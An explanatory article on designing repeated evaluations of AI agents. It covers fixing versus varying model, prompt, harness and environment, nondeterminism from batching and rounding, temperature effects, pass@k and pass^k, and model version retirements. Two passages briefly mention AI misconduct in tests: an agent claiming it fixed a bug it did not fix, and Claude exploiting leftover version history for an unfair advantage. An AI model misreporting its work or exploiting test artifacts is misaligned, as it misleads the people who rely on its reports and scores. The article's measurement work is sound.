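# When to fix and when to vary the model, prompt, tools and environment in repeated tests of AI systems

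## What do repeated tests measure when the configuration is fixed, and when it is varied?

In an evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks, score its output and report how many tasks it got right. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and governments and buyers use them to judge what a system can do. Many of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that repeatedly use tools and act on the results until they finish the task or run out of time. An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nobody has changed the setup. Testers therefore repeat their runs, and the spread of results across repeats of the same setup is called run-to-run variability.

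A tester who repeats a test can either hold every part of the setup at one recorded value or deliberately change some parts from run to run. Both approaches produce a percentage, but the two percentages estimate different quantities.

### One run, part by part

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a coding task in which the agent must fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password field. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, packages each task as a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. Docker runs containers, which are isolated sets of files and programs that behave much like small separate computers.

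The run begins when the testing software starts a fresh container with the faulty program inside. The container is part of the environment, which is everything the agent acts on and runs in: files, memory, processor time, the network, outside services and, in tests of customer-service agents, a simulated user. The harness, which is the software around the model (many papers call it a scaffold), then builds the prompt from standing instructions, the text of the task and a description of the available tools. Here, these might be tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates a reply under certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through the problem before it answers.

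The model's reply is a request to read the login code. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. After some rounds of this, the model has edited the code and run the tests. The harness stops the run when the model reports that it has finished or when a limit on time or turns is reached.

Then the grader turns the run into a score. In Anthropic's example, one grader is a pair of tests that try to log in with an empty password and a null one. Another is a language model that rates code quality against written criteria, and a third checks that the security log recorded a blocked login. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state of the environment at the end. The two can differ, for example when an agent writes that it has fixed the bug but hasn't.

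The configuration is everything in this account apart from the tasks: model, settings, prompt, harness, tools, environment and grader. The border with the task is a little untidy, since the wording of the bug report belongs to the task while the standing instructions around it belong to the configuration. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the whole arrangement as a function:

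$$\text{EvalScore}_i(t) = f(\text{Task}_i, \text{Agent}, \text{Env}, \text{Scorer})$$

Here $i$ is the task number, $t$ is the run number, and "Agent" means the model together with its tools. Changing any of the four arguments can change the score, and the score can also vary from run to run when all four stay the same.

Some parts of the configuration affect the agent during a run, while the grader acts only afterward. Terminal-Bench's maintainers number the benchmark's versions according to this difference. If they change a prompt, a tool or the memory available to the agent, everyone has to run the tasks again, because the agent might have behaved differently. If they change only the grader, old runs just need to be rescored.

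### Three causes of a lower score

Suppose a team runs the login task and 99 others every night, and the success rate, the share of runs that succeed, falls from 80% to 74%. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* points out that end-to-end benchmarks do not usually show what went wrong in such a case. The whole drop may be due to chance. If it is not, there are three main possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

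A model regression is a lasting loss of performance caused by the model or its settings. For example, a provider might quantise a model, which means storing its internal numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster and more cheaply. The model would keep its name but could solve fewer tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, lists quantisation as one way a model may reach users in a degraded state. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether an optimised version of a model has lost accuracy.

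A defect in the harness, the software surrounding the model, can lower scores even though the model is unchanged. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model appeared to be better than an older one. The newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a harness defect that had been lowering the older model's scores. Much of the improvement disappeared once an engineer repaired the harness.

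Environmental noise is variation in results caused by the test environment. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the typical cause is memory. If the system kills a container as soon as it exceeds its guaranteed memory, a brief spike can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, though the same agent may pass the same task an hour later.

Noise often does not average out. If many runs hit the same memory limit, they fail together, and Anthropic warns that such runs are no longer independent evidence about the agent. Environments also change permanently. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe environments that drift after a benchmark's release because the outside software they depend on has changed. On a chart of nightly scores, this drift can look just like a model regression.

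Faulty graders and tasks can also distort scores, and real cases often have several causes. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from these two scores how much the original harness alone had lowered the first one.

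### One configuration or a family of them

Pinning means holding a part of the configuration at one recorded value across runs. Deliberate variation means changing a part according to a plan, in order to measure its effect. To see what each estimates, let $p_i(c)$ be the probability that the system passes task $i$ under configuration $c$. Repeated runs of a pinned configuration over $n$ tasks estimate

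$$P(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(c),$$

while runs spread over a family $C$ of configurations estimate the weighted average

$$P(C) = \sum_{c \in C} w(c)\,P(c),$$

where the weights $w(c)$ add up to one and reflect how often each configuration occurs in use, or are simply equal.

Suppose a team has five reasonable versions of its standing instructions, with true success rates of 80%, 74%, 70%, 62% and 54%, an average of 68%. A thousand runs with the first version will give an estimate close to 80%. Ten thousand will make that estimate more precise but provide no information about the average. Runs spread evenly over all five versions will give an estimate close to 68%, although no single version has that success rate. If the team ships only the first version, it needs the 80% figure. If its customers write their own instructions, 80% is badly misleading, and the range from 54% to 80%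 probably matters more to them than the average. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the point to language researchers who use AI models to rate texts: consistent results from one configuration do not indicate that another acceptable prompt or model would have led to the same findings.

Pinning is the natural choice for detecting a change over time. Variation that nobody planned or recorded ruins the comparison. For example, if Monday's runs use the first version and Friday's use the fourth, the score drops by 18 points even though the model hasn't changed. A team can also vary the version deliberately and still detect a change, provided it uses the same five versions in the same proportions on both days.

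Comparisons between models are harder, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. NAAIMES advises testers to always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but to decide how strictly to standardise the prompt and settings based on what they want to learn. If they want to find out what a model is capable of, a prompt that works badly with that model is little help. NAAIMES also recommends testing under conditions close to those of real use, which can make products harder to compare because two products rarely run under the same conditions.

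### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. A chemist who measures the lead in a water sample five times gets five slightly different values, and a second laboratory's five values may all be a little higher. Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for variation within a laboratory and variation between laboratories.

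JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, requires repeated measurements on the same or similar objects over a short period, with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Under JCGM's reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. Repeatability and reproducibility are how closely results agree under these two conditions, respectively. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the first part of the standard ISO 5725, treats repeatability as describing the smallest variability a method shows and reproducibility the largest, with intermediate conditions in which some factors vary and others do not.

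The arithmetic is short. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out the ISO 5725 model for measurement $j$ in laboratory $i$:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + L_i + E_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2.$$

The general mean is $\mu$, the laboratory's offset from it is $L_i$, and the error of a single measurement is $E_{ij}$. The reproducibility variance $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between laboratories plus the repeatability variance. The same model applies to repeated tests of AI systems if configurations take the place of laboratories. The first version of the instructions has an offset of plus 12 points from the family average of 68%. More runs with that version bring the average of the errors $E_{ij}$ closer to zero but do not change the 12-point offset.

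The analogy is useful for thinking about test design, but it has limits. ISO 5725 covers measurements on a continuous scale, whereas a single agent run usually passes or fails. The model above also assumes the same repeatability variance in every laboratory. Pass-or-fail results violate that assumption when success rates differ, because the variance of one run with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at a success rate of 80% and 0.25 at 50%.

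Two details of the definitions, the short period of time and the sameness of the object, matter more for AI than they might seem to. A tester who reaches a model over the internet and spreads the repeats over a month may be measuring several versions of it. The task can also change between runs. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs, which made the task easier for later runs. JCGM advises that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not, so reporting only the number of runs is not enough.

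Computing and metrology use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" differently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the definitions of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. By these definitions, a result is reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the team can obtain it with materials developed independently. The ACM's reproducibility is rather close to a metrologist's repeatability, because the procedure and measuring system stay the same. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) stays nearer to metrology, using "repeatability" for the consistency of answers to an identical prompt and "reproducibility" for their consistency across rewordings of the same question. A reader who meets either word in an AI paper should check what changed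 between tests.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is a part of the test that takes more than one value, such as the model in a comparison of two models. Statisticians classify factors by the conclusion the tester wants to draw. Penn State's *Random Effects and Introduction to Mixed Models* defines a factor as fixed if the researcher cares about the particular values chosen, and random if those values are a sample from a larger population. A company choosing between two models treats the model as fixed, since it will buy one of those two. If it tests them with five wordings of a prompt only because it had to use some wording, the wording is random. A fixed factor still takes several values during the test, unlike a pinned part, which keeps one value throughout.

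If the five versions of the instructions are the only ones anyone will use, the team can measure their average of 68% as precisely as it likes by doing enough runs. If they are a sample from the many versions that customers might write, the average for that wider population has a standard error of about 4.6 points (the standard deviation of the five rates, 10.2 points, divided by the square root of five). The team can reduce that error only by testing more versions, not by running the same five more times.

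In 1973 Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies to AI evaluation. Psychologists would test people on a particular list of words, treat the list as fixed, and then report a finding about language in general when the result was specific to the words on that list.

When testers treat a factor as random, they need to specify which population the sample represents. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a test as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions that the tester might have used instead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) concludes that reliability depends on the benchmark, what the tester is measuring, the universe to which the result should extend, and the design of the test. That universe can't be determined from the statistics. For example, treating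 prompts as a random factor doesn't make five prompts that one engineer wrote in an afternoon a sample of everyone's prompts, because they were drawn only from that engineer's.

### The same choice for the tasks

The choice between a fixed set and a sample also arises for tasks, although they are not part of the configuration. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

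Uncertainty about an agent's accuracy on a benchmark can be much smaller than uncertainty about its accuracy on the larger pool of tasks the benchmark was drawn from. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always solves 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and never solves the other 50. Every run gives exactly 50%, so its accuracy on the benchmark is certain. But if the 100 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error for the pool is about 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 60% however many times the same tasks are repeated.

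Real agents fall between these extremes but show the same pattern. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, notes that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions, and that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

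Generalized accuracy, like any estimate that treats a factor as random, assumes that the sample resembles the population, but benchmark makers often select tasks for other reasons. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because the latest models solved them five times out of five. This is sensible for distinguishing strong models, but it leaves a poor sample of ordinary command-line work.

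Whether to fix or vary the tasks is a separate decision from whether to fix or vary the configuration. A team that wants to know whether last night's update broke its product needs the same tasks and the same configuration as before. A hospital about to buy a finished product can keep the configuration the vendor delivers, but should test it on tasks that represent the hospital's own work. Someone who wants to know whether a leaderboard's ranking depends on the harness keeps the tasks fixed and varies the harness. The claim that a model "can fix security bugs" covers tasks and configurations beyond those tested, so supporting it requires a sample of both.

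## Why do results differ between runs when nothing has been changed?

The agent that repairs the login program on Monday may fail on Tuesday with the same model, prompt and container. Sometimes the cause is outside the model, such as a memory limit, but runs also differ when the environment behaves identically every time. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a simulated clock, fixed random seeds, pinned model versions and the lowest temperature setting, but its scores still vary between runs. Most of the variation comes from eight of its 33 tasks, in which the agent must make timing decisions under tight limits.

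### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit. The sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

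At temperatures above 0, the software draws each token at random, so two runs can differ within a few words. Computers produce random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so reusing the seed should in principle reproduce the draws. On a server that handles many requests at once, the usual sampling routine does not guarantee this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Each request gets its own seed, and the same input and seed then give the same token, provided the logits are also identical. On most servers, the logits differ slightly between runs.

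### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format much coarser than the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 can store only numbers about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. But if the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

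Producing one token takes a huge number of such sums, and their order can change between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit. Unpredictable finishing order is still a common explanation, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of the sums to the scheduling of parallel threads.

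Results differ because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, changes between runs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If the server has only one request, it splits the sum between two processor units to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If it has four requests, it gives each unit whole sums, and the unit adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. Both methods are correct, but they round differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this account. It reports that results were bitwise identical when the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same, but that a different batch size could change them.

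The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A tester who sends the same prompt twice to a hosted model cannot see or control the batch size.

### One different token

These rounding errors are tiny and usually don't affect the output, but they matter when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91% in one setting, and the model continued its answer with "know". In another setting, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

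Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single difference tends to spread. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, the next one came almost immediately in most answers.

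The effect on scores depends heavily on the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the larger test MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the divergences evidently had little effect on the total score. Strictly speaking, a change of GPU is a change of configuration, but customers of a hosted model rarely know which GPUs they are using.

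### The cost of deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines, known as kernels, so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. This batch-invariant inference is slower because the kernels can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

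Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS cut the average to 34%, with most cases between 25% and 45%. For much larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source program for running models, reduced throughput by up to 74%. One workload took 124 seconds instead of 37. Their alternative fills every batch to a constant size with dummy entries, so that the ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. It raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant mode. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text normally, then recheck it in fixed-size blocks and redo whatever fails, so that only requests that need determinism are slowed down.

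The overhead of making results repeatable may depend mostly on engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, calls the overhead of its batch-invariant text generation negligible, and *Detent* (November 2026) describes batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed. Using FP32 throughout is a blunter remedy that doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, and needs 34% less memory than full FP32.

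None of these methods guarantees the same output on different hardware. More importantly, a repeatable run isn't necessarily representative. If both the inference and the environment are fully deterministic, each task passes every time or fails every time, so ten repeats give the tester no more information than one. But a user with a different seed, or one extra word in the request, may well get the other result. Determinism is most valuable for debugging, when an engineer needs to reproduce a particular failure. To estimate a success rate, testers need runs with different seeds.

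### From a different token to a different solution

An agent has more opportunities to diverge than a model that answers a single question, because what the agent writes determines what it looks at next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to change Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop directly over a "Paginator" object.

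The first 93 tokens of the two runs were the same. At token 94, the first run's text turned to searching for the Paginator class, and the second's to checking the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. Each run's search results went into its own conversation, so from then on the runs differed in information as well as wording. The first run inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second found the right place and passed.

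This pair comes from a large study of run-to-run variability in agents. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the agent's repair works. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding agents (DeepSWE-preview), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. Each of the 12 resulting configurations ran ten times through all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

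The table gives the mean success rate of each configuration, in percent, and the standard deviation over its ten passes, in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
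| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The study's abstract reports standard deviations "exceeding 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0", but this is true of only three of the twelve configurations in the table. Three others are at 1.5 and six are below it.

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The widest gap was for Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. These gaps are about what one should expect, since the range of ten draws from a normal distribution averages roughly three standard deviations. The range tends to widen with more passes, so it means little without the number of repeats. A new agent that beats an old one by two or three points in a single pass may have done so by chance, and the smaller the difference, the more passes it takes to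 find out.

Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the first different token came at a median position of 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that longer tasks will therefore vary more. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and an early difference in wording is often harmless. They also did not study harnesses that shorten or summarise the conversation as it grows, as many commercial products do.

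### What temperature 0 does to a test

Many testers set the temperature to 0 to get stable results. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, argues that this does not guarantee identical output but confines the variation to the few items on which the model gives two answers almost equal probability. This seems right for short answers. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a question-answering system at temperature 0 whose scores differed by at most 0.84 points over 1,540 questions.

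In the 60,000-run study, by contrast, the standard deviation was no lower at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and it was higher in four. I would not conclude that temperature 0 makes agents less stable, since a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter, but there is no sign that it makes them more stable. Another agent, in *EnvPilot* (2026), scored 75.0%, 69.6% and 77.7% in three trials at temperature 0. The test had only 112 tasks, and chance alone could produce a spread of that size if every task were equally uncertain, so the contrast with *MemCode* is partly due to the smaller test.

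Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how the system performs. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent, and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym. A team that ships this model at its recommended temperature but tests it at 0 would badly underestimate its success rate. Devstral-2's results hardly changed. Neither did those of Qwen3-32B, the model DeepSWE-preview was built on, when tested with nano-agent, so DeepSWE-preview's sensitivity probably came from its additional training.

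Some recent models no longer let testers choose the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting and that OpenRouter will ignore it. A test script that sets the temperature to 0 would then run without an error, but at whatever temperature the provider uses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) found that Amazon's Bedrock service rejected such a request for Claude Opus 4.8.

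Averaging over repeated runs gives more stable scores than relying on a single greedy run. With greedy decoding, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. When Yuan and colleagues sampled from the same model at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of its average score across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. They recommend repeated sampling when resources allow, and FP32 for anyone who has to rely on a single greedy run.

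### Success at least once and success every time

A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds small, but it describes the total over 500 tasks, in which lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. Individual tasks are much less stable. Two measures bring this out: pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a tester has run a task $m$ times and $c$ of those runs succeeded, the estimates for that task are

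$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

and the figures for a whole benchmark are the averages over its tasks. The symbol $\binom{m}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. Take a task that succeeded in seven runs out of ten. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the task contributes 21/252, or 8%, to pass^5. It contributes 100% to pass@5, because with only three failures any five runs must include a success. When $k$ is 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate.

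DeepSWE-preview, with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on one try. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) was 15.5%. Five attempts would therefore be expected to give both passes and failures on 37.4% of tasks, the difference between these two figures. The agent's results were unstable on more than a third of the benchmark, although its total score varied by only a point or two.

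The figures also show that some tasks were much harder for the agent than others. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual pass@5 was much lower because the agent almost never solved some tasks, and the actual pass^5 was higher because it nearly always solved others.

The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who can run a test suite and try again after a failure cares about pass@k, while a company whose agent issues refunds needs something closer to pass^k. Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate the gap between the two. Devstral-2, with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, gained 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, the largest gain of all 12 configurations.

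### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

Two agents might both score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by having an even chance on every task. Mustahsan and colleagues propose the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to tell such agents apart:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the average scores of different tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated runs of the same task. The first agent has an ICC of 1, and the second has an ICC of 0.

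A study in October 2025 ran several models 64 times per question on two benchmarks, using all 165 questions from GAIA and a random 50 from FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools, and have three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require combining information from several documents. The table shows the results for two models with web search.

| Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
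|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Mustahsan and colleagues' Level 3 figures imply a variance between repeats ($\sigma_w^2$) of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results changed more from run to run. I therefore think they are mistaken to read these results as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. GPT-4o was consistent in that it failed nearly every question nearly every time. Its ICC is low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it, which left the variance between questions ($\sigma_b^2$) close to zero. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had both the lower ICC and the larger variance between repeats, so there the lower ICC does reflect a less consistent agent. Anyone who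 reports an ICC should also report $\sigma_w^2$, as Mustahsan and colleagues advise.

Some of $\sigma_w^2$ comes from sources other than the model. The agents searched the live web, a language model graded the answers, and any run longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure. Slow searches and inconsistent grading therefore show up as inconsistency in the agent.

The ICC settled after about 8 to 16 repeats on Levels 1 and 2 and about 32 on Level 3. With fewer repeats, the estimates were too high. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 after two repeats to 0.341 after eight and 0.304 after 64. Much of this decline comes from the formula, which estimates $\sigma_b^2$ from the variance of the task averages. With $T$ repeats, that variance also includes $\sigma_w^2/T$ of noise, which is half the variance between repeats when $T$ is 2. For GPT-4o on Level 1, this noise alone would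 give an estimate of about 0.64 after two repeats, and the published value is 0.648. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$, the standard correction, would remove most of the error, so a tester who applies it can probably use fewer than 32 repeats. More repeats cannot make up for Level 3 having only 26 questions.

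## Which parts of a configuration can be held fixed, and how?

How well a tester can hold part of a configuration fixed depends mainly on who controls it. A team can save its standing instructions in a file and send exactly the same text a year later, but it cannot save a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, or the live web that an agent searches.

Whether a pin keeps something fixed also depends on whether it refers to a name or to contents. A name such as "latest" can refer to different things at different times. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character changes the hash. If two runs recorded the same hash for the prompt file, they used the same prompt. Testers can hash prompts, tool definitions, harness code, container images and graders, but for a model behind someone else's interface they have only a name and some indirect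 checks.

### Model names and versions

Providers often offer one model under two names. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a dated name refers to a single version. OpenAI's alias gpt-4o, for example, first pointed to a version dated May 13, 2024, and later to one dated August 6. A nightly test that requests an alias can therefore switch models without anyone editing the test. Requesting the dated name prevents this. Testers should also log the model name returned with each response, because it may differ from the one they requested.

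A dated model name does not guarantee that the system behind it stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers may quietly quantise the model or change the software or hardware that runs it. Faults can also change the model's responses. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

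Testers have the most control over open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. They can hash the downloaded file to check that it hasn't changed, and run it on rented or owned hardware for as long as they need. They then also need to hold fixed the program that runs the model.

### Retired models

A baseline on a hosted model ends when the provider withdraws the model. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lets programmers choose among models from several developers, and in late 2026 the selection changed almost every month. GitHub (2026) retired Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on September 1 and suggested three replacements. It set October 2 as the retirement date for one and retired the other two on November 16, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026), which compares GitHub's November notices. One line of Google models changed just as quickly.

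| Date in 2026 | Retired from Copilot | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5 |
| September 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| October 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 |
| October 19 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| November 16 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| December 14 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

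A team that moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 in September, and then to Opus 5, would have had one baseline that lasted 31 days and another that lasted 45. GitHub gives about a month's notice. It announced the October 19 retirements on September 18.

A model retired from one product may still be available elsewhere. Copilot drops Claude Fable 5 on December 14, but Anthropic lists it as active until at least June 9, 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember*). A team that tests through Anthropic's own interface can keep that baseline for longer, though it will no longer be testing Copilot.

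GitHub automatically enables the suggested replacements for retired models at companies that have kept its default setting. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a workflow that requests a retired model by name will fail. For a tester, this is better than a silent switch, which would mix results from two models. Such mixing may already be possible, because GitHub removed Opus 5 from Copilot's menu but kept it for "runtime refusal fallback". KBY Technologies takes this to mean that Opus 5 may still handle a request that the chosen model declines.

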